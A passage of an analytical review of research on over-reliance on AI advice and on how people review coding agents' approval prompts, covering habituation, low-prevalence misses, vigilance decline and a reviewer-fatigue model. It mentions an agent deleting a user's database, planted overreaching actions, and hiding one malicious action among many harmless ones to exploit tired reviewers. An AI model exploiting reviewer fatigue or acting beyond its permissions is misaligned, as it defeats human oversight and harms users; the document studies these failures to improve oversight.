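Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that the experiments had not shown complacency. To call people complacent, they said, is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). They argued that an operator with several instruments can look at only one or two at a time. The best way to divide those looks depends on how often each instrument shows a problem and how serious a missed problem would be. Even an operator who follows the best strategy will be looking elsewhere when some failures occur. An operator can therefore miss failures while monitoring perfectly, and is complacent only if they look less often than the best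 strategy requires.

In the more reliable of the constant conditions in the 1992 experiment, the computer missed two malfunctions in each ten-minute block, and each lasted 10 seconds if nobody responded. A failure was therefore present for at most 20 of the 600 seconds, so a glance at a random moment would find one at most once in 30 times. Each glance also took the person's eyes off the joystick, so looking made sense only if the benefit of catching a failure was at least 30 times the harm from a glance.

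Suppose someone weighed all this up and decided to glance every 30 seconds. Each failure would be visible for 10 seconds, so this person would catch about a third of them. Real people don't look at such regular intervals, but a detection rate that looks terrible could still come from a sensible division of attention. To rule that out, researchers would have to work out the best strategy and measure how often people actually looked. The early experiments by Parasuraman's and Skitka's groups did neither, and only recorded which events people responded to.

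Those experiments also give some evidence against the view that missing failures on the meters was a reasonable trade-off for doing well at the other tasks. The group with changing reliability caught far more failures and did not do significantly worse with the joystick or the fuel. This suggests that the other group could have watched the meters better without doing much worse elsewhere, although with only 24 participants a modest decline could have gone undetected. People were also no better at finding failures when there were seven to find than when there were two, which is hard to explain if they were dividing their attention optimally.

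Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) recorded the eye movements of air traffic controllers who had an aid for spotting aircraft on conflicting paths. Controllers who missed a conflict that the aid had failed to flag had looked less at the radar display. This links the misses to where controllers looked, but showing that they looked too little would require a standard for how much is enough.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply one in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation, worked out which had the lowest penalty, and compared it with earlier data on how people had monitored the automation. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as complacent people would, but they became more efficient over time. Complacency should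 grow as people get used to a reliable machine, so Bagheri and Jamieson thought the improvement was evidence against complacency. It seems more likely that these participants were still learning how to divide their attention.

In their model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, but in the rough calculation above, a glance becomes less valuable as the machine improves. Whether researchers judge an operator complacent therefore depends partly on how they weigh a glance against a miss, and for most real jobs nobody has agreed on how to do that.

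Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected that the concept of complacency is circular. An investigator concludes that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency, then cites the missed warning as evidence of complacency. The word renames the event without explaining it, and no evidence could show that it was wrong. It also suggests that the remedy is to correct the pilot. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) later applied Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to their own field's reliance on training, procedures, design and more automation.

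Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring how people monitor separately from what they miss, as the eye-movement studies did. They can then test the concept of complacency by checking whether people who look less than they should also miss more. This works in a laboratory, where researchers control how often the machine fails and can watch hundreds of glances. Accident investigators often can't run this test, because they have only one miss and no record of the glances before it.

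An accident with an AI agent doesn't by itself prove over-reliance either. Grigorev may be right that he over-relied on the agent that deleted his database, particularly since a live database is valuable enough to justify a check even when failures are rare. To judge that, we would also need to know how often the agent had been right before and how much work it would have taken him to check.

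## Do people over-rely on today's AI advice?

Accidents such as Grigorev's come without a record of how often the system had been right before, but researchers can set that rate in an experiment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could get advice from an AI model, and all could decline to answer. The researchers made sure the model was wrong almost every time by choosing details that people seldom write about online.

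People rarely said "I don't know" when they had access to the AI. In the first experiment, they declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. In the second, which used prerecorded wrong answers, the share fell from 44% to 3%. It also fell, from 35% to 1%, when the AI's answer appeared on the screen without people asking for it.

People with the AI answered more questions and got fewer right. In the experiments that scored accuracy, those with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without the AI and 9.2% with it, so some of them must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In one experiment, average confidence also rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100.

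Three of the experiments paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. The table shows the experiment in which participants chose whether to consult the AI and those paid this way saw a reminder of these rules with every question.

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 32% | 28% |
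| No AI, paid | 41% | 27% |
| AI available, unpaid | 2% | 11% |
| AI available, paid | 8% | 16% |

Payment reduced how often people consulted the AI, from 5.3 of the six questions to about 4.5, and those who had the AI gave more right answers. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without it, which cost them money because, under these rules, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Going by the averages in the table, paid participants lost about half a cent per question without the AI and about six cents with it. A larger penalty might have closed more of the gap, but the researchers didn't try one.

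### What if the advice had usually been right?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation, because its advice was wrong. But the participants had no easy way to know that, and people who have mostly had good answers from chatbots have some reason to expect another. With a better model, the same behaviour might have served them well. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the advice is usually correct.

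In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning questions and an optional chatbot with hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Compared with having no chatbot, people's accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they still adopted its answer over 80% of the time, Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton.

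These two figures give a rough idea of how good advice has to be before relying on it pays. If the chatbot is right a fraction a of the time, the average change in accuracy is

25a − 15(1 − a),

which is positive when a is above 0.375. A chatbot that was right only 40% of the time would therefore still raise average accuracy slightly, provided that people relied on it to the same extent. On many everyday tasks, assistants do much better than that.

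So the habit that looks bad in the film experiments would usually leave people with fewer errors. It could still do harm if the remaining errors are the serious ones, as with the students who followed a cockpit aid. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, using the chatbot also made people more confident even when its answer was wrong, so their doubts would be a poor guide to which answers to recheck. The pattern persisted under time pressure, and also when people were paid and given feedback after each question.

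### The effort of disagreeing

Disagreeing with an AI often takes more work than agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when a correction took extra effort. The experiment's full results, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), are more mixed.

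Online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures by hand to control the errors. On each screen, the worker saw a table and a figure and marked the figure correct or incorrect. Half of the workers also had to type in the right value whenever they chose "incorrect".

The workers who had to type in a replacement value missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The extra step made people more reluctant to disagree without making them less accurate overall, perhaps because looking for a replacement sometimes shows that the original was right.

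Some of the missed errors probably had little to do with trust in the AI. Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. Someone who doesn't understand a rule may accept a wrong figure from any source. No group worked without the AI's suggestions, so the experiment can't separate over-reliance on the AI from not knowing the rules.

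Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more errors than sceptics did, but sceptics rejected more correct figures. This is a correlation, since nobody can assign attitudes at random. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no effect, unlike the payments in the film experiments. That may be because most workers had little chance of winning it, or because effort can't make up for not knowing the rules.

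### Are experts less easily led?

Most of these participants were members of the public doing tasks they had no stake in. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) suggest in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* that this accounts for much of the automation bias researchers report. They reviewed studies of explainable AI (systems that give reasons or evidence for their recommendations) and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. The figure of nine is approximate, because their list includes one study twice and their breakdown of it adds up to ten.

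All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Of the studies that did find it, five used crowd workers on tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and two more tested experts on tasks unlike their real ones. Where experts did show the bias on their own kind of task, the evidence for it was much weaker.

Ziadeh and Knoche think people without a stake in a task have little incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. The film experiments only partly support this, because payment reduced reliance on the AI but most of the effect remained. Experts and crowd workers also differ in what they know, and many of the studies that found the bias used harder tasks, such as predicting the future from incomplete data. The survey can't show which of these differences matters most.

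A little knowledge of AI, as opposed to the subject at hand, may not reduce over-reliance. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes a survey experiment on national security decisions with 9,000 people in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust algorithms. Automation bias appeared among people with a little more knowledge, then levelled off among those who knew the most.

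Even trained experts can do badly when an AI gives them wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

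The group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the errors must have lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

The researchers attribute this loss to automation bias, but the trial had no group working without AI. A physician who recognised a bad recommendation and ignored it would still have missed the help that the other group got from a good one. So some of the 14-point loss could have occurred even if nobody had over-relied on ChatGPT.

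A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gives stronger evidence that the physicians could have resisted some of the errors. All 72 physicians got recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation based on three other models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the uncertainty is wide (1.4 to 13.9 points).

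### How a better average can contain new errors

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, on the routine task of estimating what percentage of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. Each participant judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

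The AI was very accurate on only about half of the images, but it still reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI ended up on the wrong side, as the AI did. In 29 others, the AI's estimate corrected a wrong judgement. The rate of experts being misled must have been higher than 7% among cases where a correct expert faced a wrong AI, because the 7% is a share of all assisted judgements, including those where the AI was right.

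It may seem odd that the average error fell although more of these switches were for the worse than for the better. The explanation lies in how people combine two estimates. A standard model treats the final estimate as a weighted average,

final = (1 − w) × own + w × AI,

where w is the weight on the AI's advice. Suppose the true share of tumour cells is 24%. A pathologist first says 10%, sees the AI's 44%, and settles on 27%, which means that w is 0.5. Her error has shrunk from 14 points to 3, but she is now on the wrong side of the line.

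In the study, experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own (0.44 against 0.55). That isn't excessive in itself, because averaging two equally good, independent estimates is usually sensible. People typically move only about 30% of the way toward advice. But the experts also moved toward poor AI estimates, though less.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common. There were 19 in each set of 280 judgements, with and without the countdown. The errors in them were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it. With so few cases this is only suggestive, but the experts also put more weight on the AI overall when they were short of time. More experienced people put less weight on it.

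Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of tumour cells are known to vary widely, so pathologists who repeated the task alone after two weeks would probably also have reversed some of their judgments. Rosbach and colleagues did not include a group that repeated the task without AI.

### When people ignore good advice

Under-reliance on advice is roughly what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both under-reliance and over-reliance in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions, then saw an AI's answer with cited medical sources and could change their own.

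Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, a net gain of 87, or 11.8 percentage points. Reporting only the average would make the AI look safer than it was, because it would leave out the 23 decisions that changed for the worse.

When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician adopted the AI's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians therefore failed at about the same rate in both situations, but the first was much more common, with 171 cases compared to 48. They passed up good advice 61 times and gave in to bad advice 17 times, so under-reliance led to more wrong answers than over-reliance did.

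By the study's counts, the AI answered correctly in about 87.5% of the decisions, and the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. The questions came from exam-like benchmarks and the AI may do worse on real patients, so this doesn't show that physicians should always copy it. But telling these physicians to trust the AI less would have lowered their scores, unless it also helped them see when to distrust it.

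The physicians tried to tell good advice from bad by judging whether the cited sources supported the AI's answer. This generally worked, since the AI was right more often when the sources did support it. But it failed badly in some of the cases where the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the AI's wrong one, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to see support for it.

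Randomised trials point to under-reliance too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, even though GPT-4 did very well alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 clinicians, with the AI giving either the first opinion or the second. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews these trials, both arrangements beat conventional resources, but working with the AI was not clearly better than the AI alone.

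The measured gain from AI assistance can depend on which labels are treated as correct. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), AI assistance raised the accuracy of 51 people labelling medical images from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against the original labels. Measured against an independent standard from radiologists on 27 unambiguous cases, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, about half as much. If the labels treated as correct contain errors that the AI shares, people who adopt those errors from the AI will appear to have improved.

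### Does unaided skill fade?

A doctor could follow an AI exactly as often as its accuracy warrants and still get worse at working without it. Bainbridge expected operators in automated plants to lose skill in the same way. To detect this loss, researchers have to test people without the AI after a long period of use, and none of the experiments above did that.

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who perform colonoscopies, which use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Three months after AI support was introduced, the doctors' ability to detect tumours without it had dropped by about 6%, according to Bengio and colleagues. The study measured detection, which is the skill that matters, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes over those months, such as different patients or a heavier workload. It also doesn't show whether the skill would return if the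 doctors went back to working alone.

Surveys of how people see their own thinking are much weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a questionnaire about their own critical-thinking habits. Such a questionnaire doesn't test how well people reason, and people who already think less critically may use AI more.

Loss of skill could also increase over-reliance. In the pathology study, participants with more years of practice relied on the AI less, and most had presumably learned the job without it. Doctors who train with an AI from the start may not get the same protection from experience, but nobody has followed them long enough to find out.

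## Why do people stop reading approval prompts?

People often approve an agent's actions without reading the prompts that describe them, whereas a doctor who follows an AI's bad advice has usually read it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The types included running destructive commands and reading files that hold passwords.

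Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved prompts without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Knowing about the danger didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, but they make ignorance of the risk an unlikely explanation.

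Research from before AI agents offers four better explanations. People get used to a prompt that looks the same every time, and they rarely encounter the dangers they are supposed to catch. Their attention declines when they monitor something for a long time. The prompt also interrupts what they are trying to do.

### Getting used to the prompt

Habituation is a weakening response to something that recurs. On the usual account, the brain forms a model of what it has seen, compares each new sight with the model, and responds less when the two match. People can therefore stop reading prompts without deciding to. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, reports that in brain scans of people looking at security warnings, activity in the visual areas dropped sharply on only the second viewing.

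An early study by Sunshine and colleagues (2009) found that people remembered how they had answered previous browser warnings and gave the same answer to new ones, even when the risk had changed. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed this process over three weeks, using warnings much like an agent's approval prompts. In the study, 102 students installed apps on their own phones from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. The students had been told to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz on those four.

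At the start, the students refused 87% of these apps. By the end, those whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76%.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so habituation doesn't require many prompts a day. The rarity of forbidden permissions can't explain the decline, because more than a third of the warnings contained one. But nothing bad happened to students who broke the rule, so some may have concluded that the rule didn't matter.

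Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. In the online experiment in *The Fog of Warnings*, people who had got used to a frequent notification unrelated to security paid less attention to a one-off security warning and were less likely to obey it. The paper attributes this to the resemblance between the messages, not to tiredness. This is worrying for approval prompts, since a request to list a folder can look almost identical to a request to delete it.

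### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in visual search, where people look through images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also appears in radiologists and airport security officers, and that training doesn't remove it.

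The losses can be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time.

One explanation is that people who keep finding nothing start to demand stronger evidence before they report finding something. This is sensible up to a point, just as it is sensible for operators to ignore an alarm that is nearly always false. Suppose only 2 in 1,000 commands are dangerous, and an odd-looking option is 20 times as common in dangerous commands as in harmless ones. A command with that option has only about a 4% chance of being dangerous, but that is enough to justify a second look if the danger is losing a database.

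*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, that people searching for rare targets stop paying attention more often and miss the targets that appear while they are thinking about something else. Either process could affect someone approving an agent's commands.

### Time on watch

Bainbridge's warning that people can't watch a quiet display for much more than half an hour goes back to research that Norman Mackworth began during the Second World War. British airmen searching the sea for German submarines by radar missed more signals the longer they watched, even though they were trained and clearly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to find out why. He built a simulated display, the Clock Test, on which people watched a moving pointer for an occasional double step. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more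 slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

Urging people to pay special attention made no difference, but a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, shows that the cause of the decline is still disputed. People may become worse at telling signals from the background, become more reluctant to report doubtful signals, or stop paying attention for a while.

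Mackworth's signals vanished within moments, so people could miss one just by looking away, whereas an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for medical scans, which also stay in view until the reader moves on. The research on rare targets is therefore a closer parallel to approval prompts. Mackworth's work is most relevant to long sessions, where it suggests that the fiftieth prompt will get less attention than the fifth, even if both are equally easy to read.

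### Interrupting the work

Mackworth's volunteers had nothing to do but watch, whereas someone using an agent is usually in the middle of other work. To judge a prompt properly, they have to stop, work out what the command would do and then find their place again, so clicking "allow" is the quickest way to get back to work.

Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents existed. When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software may interrupt with a warning about an allergy, a high dose or a clash with another medicine. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts, depending on the study. It is hard to say how many of these overrides were due to the interruption, because many alerts are about something the doctor already knows or that doesn't apply to the patient,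 and overriding those is correct. The flight simulator experiments are clearer evidence that a competing task matters, because people in them caught failures very well when they had only the meters to watch.

### What 1,053 testers did

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a direct test of how well people review an agent's commands. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester allowed it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

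Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) stopped the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. About 17% stopped it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer stopped far more of the same commands.

The closest forerunner is an experiment in *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013). Online workers spent two and a half minutes repeatedly dismissing the same dialog box by clicking "yes". Then a line of text in the box changed and told them to click "no" to finish early. Only 14% of those with an ordinary dialog clicked "no" the first time the new text appeared. In another group, the text changed after 22 dialogs and 13% noticed at once, so attention had apparently fallen about as far as it would by then. *Harder to Ignore?*, also by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, later varied how often the dialog appeared.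 According to Vance and colleagues, the share of people who noticed the change at once was about three times as high when the dialog appeared least often.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, but it accounts for few of the misses in Anthropic's study. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, about 179 would have stopped the command instead of 143, and about 870 would still have let it through. Some testers may already have had habits from their ordinary work, which would fit the finding that habituation recovers only partly overnight. Others may not have understood the command, or may have had no reason to care.

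The last possibility is serious because the testers weren't working on their own code, and anyone who guessed that the environment was disposable could reasonably have approved anything. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite an online-banking study in which two thirds of people playing a role ignored every sign that the site was unsafe, compared with one third of those who used their own passwords. Nobody knows whether having something to lose would also have halved the misses among Anthropic's testers, but if it had, they would have stopped about 57% of the dangerous commands. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful and would bias the result in the opposite direction.

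The decline during the session has other possible explanations. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who clicks "allow" without reading gets through prompts faster and is more likely to reach the fiftieth, so the late group may have contained more people who never read prompts. Later commands may also differ from earlier ones. A request to delete a folder might look odd in the first five minutes of a project but normal during cleanup at the end.

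Anthropic had an interest in the result, because a low human catch rate was its main argument for making automatic review the default for many customers. Willison (2026), in a post about the announcement of that change, wanted more independent confirmation of its claims about planted instructions, but readily agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real". The study gives good reason to think that people miss many dangerous prompts, but its 13.6% catch rate may not hold for developers working on code they care about.

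### A second experiment with a much higher catch rate

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied people who did not work in software. One group of 34 had to allow or deny each of an assistant's 18 actions over a simulated day of everyday tasks such as email and travel. Yan had planted seven actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

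This group allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40.3%. They were most likely to allow the ones that looked harmless. Thirty of the 34 people allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group allowed about 32% of the overreaching actions. They also allowed 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't just refusing everything.

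Yan's participants had nothing at stake either, so a lack of stakes can't by itself explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. The studies differed in several ways that older research suggests matter. Overreach made up 39% of the actions in Yan's study, while Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts in a few minutes, with no coding in between. Their prompts also described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. The comparison can't show which difference mattered most, but it does show that there is no single human catch rate.

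### What an approval rate can't tell us

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. It acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe, but thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because even careful reviewers approve nearly everything when few prompts are dangerous. If 2 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of them, and someone who approves everything without reading approves 100%. The table adds two reviewers who both approve 97%.

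| Reviewer, per 1,000 prompts | Dangerous prompts stopped (of 2) | Harmless prompts rejected (of 998) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Never reads | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches the danger and is also fussy | 2 | 28 | 97% |
| Fussy but misses the danger | 0 | 30 | 97% |

In general, if a fraction p of prompts are dangerous, the reviewer stops a fraction c of those and rejects a fraction f of the harmless ones, then

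approval rate = 1 − pc − (1 − p)f.

The catch rate, c, is what matters for safety, but its effect on the approval rate is multiplied by p, the share of commands that are harmful. With p at 0.002, raising c from 0 to 100% lowers the approval rate by only 0.2 percentage points. A slight change in how often people reject harmless commands, perhaps because they would rather the agent did something else first, would hide that drop.

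Measuring c requires knowing which prompts were dangerous. Researchers can plant dangerous ones, as in the two experiments above, or look for them in old sessions. The second method uses real work with real stakes, but it tends to find actions that did visible damage and miss those that a reviewer stopped or that happened to do no harm, which would make the catch rate look lower than it is.

Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so at least some of the people who approve nearly every command will reject a plan. But a plan gives them more to disagree with because it covers the whole approach, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes before the work begins.

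A plan is also easier to read. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial agents show only the raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes tell the user much more. Even a user who reads the command may not learn what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the file setup.py contains. Someone who reads several prompts like this and learns nothing has a good reason to stop reading them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who routinely inspected a line-by-line comparison of the changed code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without checking them. This fits the explanation, though these developers may simply be more inclined to inspect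 things in general.

### When people stop the prompts altogether

Many users have gone beyond skimming prompts and turned some or all of them off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad, such as allowing anything that runs through Python. The share with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

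These settings make the 97% even harder to interpret. A user who has allowed routine commands in advance no longer sees prompts for them, so the remaining prompts may be riskier than average. Approving 97% of those would be more worrying than approving 97% of prompts for all commands.

People may grant a standing permission after careful thought or out of approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may only be tired of being asked. If someone clicks "don't ask again" in a moment of impatience, the resulting rule can last for months.

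*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to act without asking. Some of these users knew the risk and accepted it because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, a prompt appeared but didn't make clear what the command would do. The reports can't be used to estimate how dangerous it is to switch prompts off, because nobody counted the users who did so without losing anything.

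### Can more prompts make people less safe?

If each prompt uses up some attention, asking about harmless actions leaves less for the dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a model of this. In the model, a piece of software called a guard gives each proposed action a risk score, allows the low-scoring ones automatically and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on how many requests have come before:

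r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)).

Here n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The catch rate then falls to 90% at the 30th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan tested this imaginary reviewer on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan deliberately included many hard cases and labelled 83 of the actions as needing either approval or blocking. A language model scored the actions that simple rules couldn't settle. The simulation then varied how many actions the guard sent to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through if either the guard or the tired reviewer allowed it.

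| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending everything was worse than sending about two thirds to three quarters. No human reviewers took part. Turan says that the result follows from the assumed shape of fatigue, and that the danger levels are high because the guard did badly on such a hard set.

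The result also depends on the guard being able to sort actions at least roughly by risk. If it chose which actions to send at random, every extra request would be as likely to be dangerous as any other. Even an exhausted reviewer would catch a fifth of the dangerous ones, so sending more would always catch more in total. Extra requests do harm only when they are less likely to be dangerous than the requests they draw the reviewer's attention away from.

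A little arithmetic shows how much safer. Suppose the reviewer currently catches a fraction r of dangerous actions, and each request lowers that by s. Asking about one more action, with probability q of being dangerous, catches qr dangerous actions on average. If D dangerous requests are still to come, the lost attention costs sD catches among them. The extra request therefore does more harm than good when

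qr < sD.

At the 30th request in Turan's example, r is 0.9 and s is 0.02. If one dangerous request is still to come, asking about another action is worthwhile only if that action has more than about a 2.2% chance of being dangerous.

Real reviewers seem to start much lower and decline more slowly. If about 50 prompts caused the entire fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study, then s is roughly 0.0024. With r at 0.17 and one dangerous request still to come, the threshold is about 1.4%, close to Turan's. In ordinary work, there is usually no dangerous request ahead. If 2 in 1,000 requests are dangerous and 50 remain, D is only 0.1 and the threshold falls to 0.14%, slightly below the average risk of 0.2%. So the principle still holds with more realistic numbers, but only for prompts that are safer than average, and a reviewer who starts at 17% provides little protection even before declining.

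An attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that sent 26%, it took about 100 harmless actions to reach that rate. These figures come from the same formula, so they aren't separate evidence that real people would miss attacks at those points.

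Yan's experiment allows a small comparison with real people. In another group, a model had already approved eight necessary actions, so 44 participants answered 10 prompts each instead of 18. They allowed 46.1% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that answered every prompt. People with fewer than half as many harmless prompts were therefore no better at refusing the overreaching ones. This doesn't contradict Turan's model, since 18 prompts would not tire a reviewer with a capacity of 25.

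## What happens when a fast agent's guesses reach an inattentive reviewer?

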